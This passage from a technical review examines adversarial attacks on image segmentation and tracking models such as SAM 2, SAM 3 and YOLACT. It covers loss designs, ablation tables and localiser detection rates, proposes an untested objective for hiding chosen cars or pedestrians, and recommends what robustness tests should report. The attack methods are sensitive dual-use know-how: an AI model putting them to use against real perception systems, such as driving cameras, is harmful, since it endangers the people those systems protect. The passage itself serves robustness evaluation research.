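The suppression loss removes the mask from the target's area and deliberately leaves the rest of the frame alone. UAP-SAM2, the attack Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) present in *Vanish into Thin Air*, tries to make the target vanish and also reinforces the background as background. Reinforcing the background would hinder DistractAttack, because the look-alikes are part of the background and must be free to receive the mask.

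The displacement loss pushes the mask onto the look-alikes. With $P_j$ for candidate region $j$ and $M$ for the predicted mask, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{disp}}=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{BCE}_{P_j}(M,1),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{a_j/0.1}}{\sum_q e^{a_q/0.1}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{BCE}_{P_j}(M,1)$ is the binary cross-entropy inside the region, which is low when the mask covers the region, and $a_j$ is the candidate's highest cosine similarity to a stored look-alike.

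The third loss changes features instead of the mask. It moves the target's features and the frame's average features towards the stored look-alikes and away from the clean target.

The weights $w_j$ matter because SAM 2 is tracking a single object. If three candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, they receive about 87, 12 and 2 per cent of the weight, so the loss depends mostly on one destination. Equal weights would push one mask to cover three unrelated regions. Gebremedhin and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the tracker's design and weakens the attack.

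### Drift, disappearance and the ablations

Gebremedhin and colleagues tested the attack on SAM 2.1 with a 100-frame window from each of 104 videos. For each video, they computed one noise pattern with a budget of 8/255 and added it to every frame. They measured two kinds of failure over the frames in which the target is visible. Drift error is the share of these frames in which the model returns a mask whose bounding box does not overlap the target's. Non-reporting error is the share in which it returns no mask.

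| Attack | Drift error (%) | Non-reporting error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 2.47 | 2.16 |
| DistractAttack | 10.83 | 15.77 |

DistractAttack's drift error is 4.4 times that of UAP-SAM2, the next strongest attack, and its non-reporting error is 7.3 times as high. Even so, the predicted box still overlapped the target at least partly in 73 per cent of frames.

These ratios apply only when the noise covers the whole video. When the attack changed only the first frame, with a budget of 4/255, drift error was 9.28 per cent and non-reporting error was 65.73 per cent. An earlier attack, VOSPGD, produced a lower drift error of 2.55 per cent but a higher non-reporting error of 69.45 per cent.

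Drift error counts a mask on bare road the same as one on a look-alike. The results by dataset only hint that masks may move to a look-alike when there is a good one and vanish otherwise. Drift error averaged 14.7 per cent on the two sets chosen for their distractors and 8.0 per cent on the two general sets, while non-reporting error was lower on the distractor sets (12.2 against 18.4 per cent). But one of the distractor sets consists of underwater videos, which differ in other ways too, and the other had slightly less drift than one of the general sets.

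The ablations show more clearly what moves the mask. They again use noise across the whole video, and the table reports tracking quality as the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes. This overlap was 0.836 without an attack, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Version | Tracking quality | Drift error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.420 | 10.83 |
| Suppression loss only | 0.631 | 2.78 |
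| Without suppression loss | 0.561 | 9.89 |
| Without displacement loss | 0.502 | 6.99 |
| Without feature loss | 0.491 | 7.78 |
| Equal weights for all look-alikes | 0.450 | 2.51 |
| Without the feature search | 0.553 | 6.55 |
| Without the rejected masks | 0.591 | 8.91 |
| Without the attention search | 0.501 | 9.34 |

Equal weights barely changed tracking quality but removed more than three quarters of the drift. Drift error was lower than in the version with no displacement loss. The same happened when the attack changed only the first frame, where drift error was 1.43 per cent with equal weights, 3.89 per cent without the displacement loss and 9.28 per cent for the full attack. This supports the explanation that competing destinations cancel out.

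The size of the effect is less certain. Another ablation, labelled "uniform routing", had a drift error of 6.55 per cent, and the paper doesn't make clear how it differs from equal weighting.

Of the three searches, the feature-based one contributed most to drift. The attack also has to update the look-alikes as the video goes on. When it used only those found in the first frame, drift error fell to 1.44 per cent.

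Trackers built to cope with distractors gave limited protection. DAM4SAM, by Videnović and colleagues, stores frames in which a distractor was correctly left outside the mask, but it was only slightly more resistant to whole-video noise. Combining two other defences raised tracking quality from 0.420 to 0.532 and left drift error at 8.45 per cent.

### What each attack has to leave intact

| Aim | Must change | Must preserve |
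|---|---|---|
| Hide every car | The labels of all cars | Other classes, if the attack is to stay unnoticed |
| BadSeg on one car | The label of the marked car | The labels of every unmarked car and the rest of the scene, and normal behaviour without the trigger |
| DistractAttack | The position of the tracked mask | At least one look-alike that SAM 2 can still segment |

BadSeg is easier to notice if any car besides the marked one disappears, so keeping the unmarked cars intact matters as much as making the marked one disappear.

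DistractAttack doesn't have to preserve a separate mask for each object, because SAM 2 is tracking only one. But objects that look like the tracked one have to remain recognisable enough to attract its mask. If the noise damaged the features of every object, the mask would be more likely to vanish than to drift. With one tracked object, coverage is 1 whether the mask moves to another car or disappears.

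An attacker sometimes does better by changing other parts of the scene too. *ADC* attacks detectors protected by a separate check for objects that don't suit their surroundings. To get one car labelled as a television, the attack also made the detector see a table in part of the background. With noise confined to the target object, the attack hid the object in 88.6 per cent of cases on Pascal VOC but changed its class in only 66.7 per cent, both much lower than with noise across the whole image.

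## What precise instance-level localisation requires

An attack doesn't need to tell one car from another if it can change the whole image, targets the whole class and is guided by the target model's own label map. It does need to if it must spare some of the cars, can change only small parts of the image, or relies on a separate localisation model that can miss cars. The cases so far suggest seven requirements for reaching every instance under these last conditions.

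| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Find every instance | Follows from the objective, which leaves out whatever the localiser misses |
| Separate instances that touch or overlap | Inferred, mainly from counting models |
| Give each instance its own term in the objective | Tested only as part of larger methods |
| Choose the support region by influence, not outline | Measured in face detection; examples only in depth prediction |
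| Check for interference | Inferred from success rates in face detection |
| Continue on instances still standing | Tested in segmentation, but pixel by pixel |
| Score each instance separately | Follows from the arithmetic of the five-car street |

A selective attack also needs a way to preserve the other instances, which BadSeg gets from its training labels. No published attack on a segmentation model appears to meet all of these requirements.

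### Finding every instance

The most reliable localiser is usually the model under attack, but its list of instances can go out of date while the attack runs. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* when they attacked Faster R-CNN, which proposes boxes and then classifies them. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), targets only the boxes on its list, but once the noise had changed the image, the detector could propose different boxes and classify some of them correctly.

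One attack enlarged its list of target boxes from about 300 per image to about 3,000, so that most of the likely object boxes lay within a few pixels of a listed one. Longer lists made the attack stronger, and the attack cut one detector's mean average precision from 69.1 to 5.9 per cent. An attack on an instance segmentation model could instead rerun the model every few steps and add any new masks to its list.

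An attacker who can't run the target model needs a separate localiser, and current ones miss many objects in busy scenes. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) tested SAM 3 on nuScenes, a driving dataset. It counted an object as found if a mask with the right name and a score of at least 0.2 overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.25. SAM 3 found 84.2 per cent of 134,565 objects, including 90.6 per cent of the cars and 77.1 per cent of the pedestrians.

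SAM 3 masked some of the other objects but gave them the wrong label. It mislabelled 13.7 per cent of traffic cones, mostly as barriers, and 19.2 per cent of construction vehicles, typically as trucks. An attacker who enters only "traffic cone" would miss those cones. Adding phrases can help, as "excavator" and "bulldozer" did for construction vehicles. A phrase can also match too much. "Person" returned people pictured on billboards, so Deniz and Koçyiğit replaced it with "pedestrian".

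The full system uses laser range measurements to turn the masks into three-dimensional boxes. It found 96 per cent of objects within 15 metres that were almost fully visible, but only 33 per cent of those more than 30 metres away and mostly hidden. Sparse laser returns explain part of that fall, so the second figure understates the detection rate from camera images alone.

SAM 3 found a smaller share of objects in orchards. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 102 photographs with an average of 39 apples each. It found 64.9 per cent of the apples, even though an IoU of 0.15 was enough to count as a match, and 2,074 of its masks matched no apple. It found a larger share of people indoors, between 88 and 98 per cent at four places on a university campus in *IndoorCrowd* (Nae, Moldoveanu and colleagues, 2026). But in the busiest place,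 with about 12 people per frame, only 52 per cent of its detections were correct.

False detections matter less to an attacker who wants to hide everything, since an extra mask mainly adds computing time. Such an attacker can lower the score threshold. When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered theirs from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes almost doubled and average precision rose most for small classes such as pedestrians. In a selective attack, a false mask could lead to changes in something the attacker meant to leave alone.

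Many localisers also have a fixed limit on the number of objects they return. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Bone Scaffold Pore Detection* (2026), a detector returned exactly 60 boxes for each of two images, which contained 116 and 143 pores. The counting model in *CountGD++* (2025) has a limit of 900 objects. Once it has counted 800, it divides the image into crops that should each hold no more than 625.

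### How two small failure rates add up

Suppose a localiser finds 80 per cent of the cars that the target model segments correctly, and the attack breaks 95 per cent of the cars found and none of those missed. Expected coverage is then 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, or 3.8 of the five cars. If the outcomes for the five cars are independent, the attack breaks all five in $0.76^5$, or about 25 per cent, of images.

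The next table repeats the calculation with the measured rates for SAM 3, still assuming that the attack succeeds on 95 per cent of the instances it finds. Seven pedestrians is roughly the average for a Cityscapes image. CrowdHuman, a dataset of dense crowds, averages 23 per image, according to *DensePed-Lite* (2026).

| Scene | Found by SAM 3 (%) | Expected coverage (%) | All hidden together (%) |
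|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cars, nuScenes rate | 90.6 | 86 | 47 |
| 7 pedestrians, nuScenes rate | 77.1 | 73 | 11 |
| 23 pedestrians, nuScenes rate | 77.1 | 73 | 0.08 |
| 12 people indoors, lowest rate | 88 | 84 | 12 |
| 39 apples | 64.9 | 62 | almost 0 |

These estimates are too low if the target model misses the same objects as SAM 3, because those objects don't need an attack.

The outcomes for cars in the same image are unlikely to be independent. Conditions that affect the whole image, such as fog, make the cars more likely to disappear together. If the localiser finds every car in the clearer half of the images and 60 per cent of the cars in the foggier half, expected coverage is still 76 per cent, but all five cars disappear in 42 per cent of images. Differences between cars in the same image make it less likely that all five disappear. If the localiser has a 96 per cent chance of finding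 each of four cars and a 16 per cent chance of finding a distant, half-hidden fifth, the average chance of finding a car is again 80 per cent, but all five disappear in only 11 per cent of images. With coverage of 76 per cent, the share of images in which all five disappear can be anywhere from 0 to 76 per cent.

The two steps can also affect each other. The cars a localiser misses tend to be small or distant, and Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are often easier to attack. Noise that covers the whole image may therefore hide some of the missed cars by accident. But if interference grows with the number of cars, the 95 per cent rate won't hold in a crowded street.

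### Separating instances that touch

A model can detect two cars without being able to tell them apart. Many vision models reduce an image of 512 × 512 pixels to a grid of 32 × 32 features, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. *RECOUNT* (2026) explains that several small objects can then fall into one cell and be represented by the same feature. Its counting method crops each dense cluster and processes the crop again at full resolution. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) notes that SAM 3 also misses or merges instances when small objects are densely packed.

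Overlap also occurs outside dense crowds. In the footage that Nae and colleagues collected, 30.3 per cent of people had a box that clearly overlapped someone else's. The highest rate, 38.3 per cent, came from a corridor with only 5.4 people per frame, where the camera pointed along the line of people walking.

A mask that merges two cars does little harm if the attacker wants both to disappear, because its pixels cover both. But an attack that treats the pair as one object may stop when only the larger car has disappeared. In a selective attack on one car, the merged mask would also target the other.

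### A term for each instance

*Fashion-Guided Adversarial Attack on Person Segmentation* (Treu, Le and colleagues, 2021) attacks YOLACT, an early real-time instance segmentation model. Its objective sums a term for every person in the image. The support region is the clothing of all these people. A separate model finds the clothing, and the attack gives it a new texture meant to pass for ordinary fabric.

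On 1,000 COCO images, the average precision of YOLACT's person masks was 18.4 after the clothing attack, compared with 58.4 after random noise. PGD, which could change the whole image, reduced it to 3.7, so confining the noise to clothing weakened the attack. But PGD lost almost all its effect when the researchers saved the images as JPEG files at quality 80. Average precision rose to 56.1 for PGD and only to 19.9 for the clothing attack, which they had trained to withstand compression.

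The loss term for each person has to cover both the class score and the mask. When Treu and colleagues attacked only the classification part of YOLACT, average precision stayed at 36.8. They acknowledge that the attack fails where the clothing model finds no clothing, but they don't report how many people in each image stayed visible.

*An Adversarial Attack Method against Specified Objects Based on Instance Segmentation* (Lang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest earlier method to precise localisation. The attacker chooses one or more objects, and the algorithm computes noise within each object's instance mask and adds the results together. The attack targets object detectors and uses the masks only as a guide.

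Lang and colleagues' attack on the detector YOLOv4 succeeded in 94.2 per cent of ImageNet cases with a single object and 92.6 per cent with several. On COCO, the figures were 95.8 and 95.5 per cent. If two objects each disappeared independently with a probability of 94.2 per cent, both would disappear in only 88.7 per cent of images. The reported drop was smaller than this, which could mean that objects tend to disappear together, or that an image counted as a success before every chosen object had gone. Lang and colleagues don't make clear whether every chosen object had to disappear.

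For a semantic segmentation model, a separate term for each instance also has to correct for size. Let $P_k$ be the pixels of instance $k$, $\ell_i$ the loss at pixel $i$, $A$ the instances to hide and $B$ those to spare. An objective that meets the requirement is

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{k\in A}\frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{i\in P_k}\ell_i\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k\in B}\frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{i\in P_k}\ell_i .$$

In the street with one car of 9,000 pixels and four of 250, a plain pixel average gives the large car 90 per cent of the weight. Here each car gets 20 per cent if all five are in $A$. The second sum preserves the other instances, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. An attacker who doesn't care about the rest of the scene can leave out the second sum.

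This objective combines ideas from several attacks, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses a simpler version that weights pixels in the target region by 0.9 and all others by 0.2. This weighting covers the rest of the image, but it protects large objects there more than small ones.

### Placing the noise and checking for interference

An outline used as the support region can give an attack too little room, and it may not contain the attack's effect. Both problems appear in Lang and colleagues' example with seven cyclists. They chose one rider and tried masks of the whole body, the upper body and the lower body. With one small mask against a complicated background, the attack still hadn't succeeded after 40,000 iterations. In another trial, a visible patch on the rider also made the detector miss the rider's bicycle.

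Yang and colleagues cropped each face's gradient by influence. For a segmentation model, an attacker could compute the gradient of one car's loss term, rank the pixels by gradient magnitude and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total. In a transformer, that set may spread over much of the image, in which case limiting the perturbation to a small region would sacrifice some of its effect. The set may also change during the attack, so the attacker would need to recompute it periodically.

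To check for interference, the attacker can hide each car alone and then attack all of them together with the same budget. If a car disappears in the first test but not in the second, the other cars' loss terms or noise interfered with the attack on it. This comparison would be new for segmentation models.

### Continuing on the instances still standing

An attack can waste effort on cars that have already disappeared. DAG avoids this at the level of pixels. At each step $m$, it finds the set $T_m$ of pixels that the model still labels correctly and computes the next change from those alone:

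$$r_m=\sum_{i\in T_m}\left[\nabla_x f_{i,\text{wrong}}-\nabla_x f_{i,\text{correct}}\right].$$

Here $f$ is the network's raw score for a class, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The attack stops when the set is empty or after 200 steps.

On 736 Pascal VOC images, DAG cut the mIoU of one fully convolutional network from 65.5 to 4.1 per cent. It needed 54 steps on average, and fewer than 1 per cent of images still had correctly labelled targets at the end. As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the noise. This left mIoU at 65.5 per cent, so the damage came from the noise's pattern, not its amount.

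DAG recalculates its set of pixels at every step, so pixels that flip back return to the set. The attack could still alternate between two groups of pixels. An attack on whole instances could reduce that risk by keeping a car in the objective until its overlap is well below the 0.5 cut-off, perhaps at 0.3, and adding the car back if its overlap recovers. Metzen and colleagues' confidence threshold for dropping pixels works similarly.

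Even then, the model's labels for the remaining cars may be hard to change. Song and colleagues, who developed EroSeg, observed that attacking correctly labelled pixels has very little effect where the model's confidence is 1. The choice of loss may be part of the reason. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's raw score has a size of $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in that class, so it is only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. DAG uses the difference between two raw scores, whose slope with respect to either score always has a size of 1. It might therefore work better on the cars that the model labels most confidently, though the EroSeg experiments didn't test this.

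### The cost, and the class-wide alternative

An attacker who only adds up the separate terms can compute their gradient once per step. But cropping each instance's gradient before the sum, as Yang and colleagues did, takes one computation per instance per step. A 20-step attack then needs 100 computations for five cars and 780 for 39 apples, compared with 20 for a single combined objective. Sapkota and colleagues measured 2.5 seconds for SAM 3 to segment one image. If each gradient computation took as long, attacking a photograph of 39 apples would take more than half an hour instead of 50 seconds.

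The attacker could save time by grouping instances that are too far apart to affect each other. For example, cars 1, 3 and 5 could share one computation, and cars 2 and 4 another. This works only if each car has a negligible influence on the others in its group.

The attacker also has to obtain the masks. Aich, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, consider it impractical to assume that an attacker has one for every object. They trained a network to produce noise without any masks. The training loss makes each patch's features less like those of the same patch in the clean image and more like those of patches elsewhere in that image. They attacked image classifiers, including ones that list all the objects in a scene, so the results don't show which individual objects the noise affected.

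A class-wide objective avoids both problems. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Category-Hidden Adversarial Attack Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, worked on hiding one category without affecting the recognition of others. The universal noise pattern in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* cut SAM 3's mIoU for text prompts in video from 68.48 to 0.00 per cent, so practically no instance can have kept a usable mask. The attacker needs no localiser to apply the pattern.

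For an attacker who can change the whole image and wants every car gone, the approach that needs the least computation is probably to start with a class-wide objective, check which cars remain and add separate terms only for those. However, a class-wide objective can't spare one car out of five, and it doesn't solve the problem of affecting all five through a small support region.

### What a robustness test should report

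If a model still segments some cars after an attack, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. A tester can find out which by attacking those cars again, removing one of the attack's limitations at a time.

| Change to the attack | Likely reason for survival if the car now disappears |
|---|---|
| Use the dataset's own masks as the localiser | The localiser missed the car or merged it with another |
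| Attack the car alone | Other instances outweighed it or interfered |
| Allow changes to the whole image | The support region was too small or in the wrong place |
| Use more steps and other attacks | The search stopped too early |

Only the cars that survive all four changes count in the model's favour, and only for the budget tested. The published results should include the localiser's name, the share of correctly segmented instances it found, and a control with shuffled noise of the same strength.

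Coverage should be broken down by the number of instances in an image and by their size and visibility, and reported with the share of images in which every instance disappeared. Checking whether the model still detects the class somewhere in the image is not a substitute for these figures. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots handling objects in clutter, points out that a detector can find the right category when the intended object isn't available. In that study, SAM 3's presence score was no better than chance at distinguishing scenes with a visible target from scenes with a hidden one.

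The results should also include each mask's overlap with the ground truth before the attack, because the IoU required for a match can change which model scores higher. When Sapkota and colleagues raised it from 0.10 to 0.50 on unattacked orchard images, the F1 score of one specialised model fell from 76.4 to 26.3 per cent, while SAM 3's fell only from 63.8 to 59.8. A model with rough masks could therefore lose many matches under an attack that barely changes its output.

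A tester who runs several attacks, as Halmosi and colleagues did, can combine the results in two ways. Suppose one attack hides cars 1, 2 and 3 and another hides cars 4 and 5. Taking the best attack for each car gives coverage of 5/5, and taking the best attack for the image gives 3/5. A test should report both figures, because the first shows that every car is vulnerable and the second shows how many cars disappeared from a single image.
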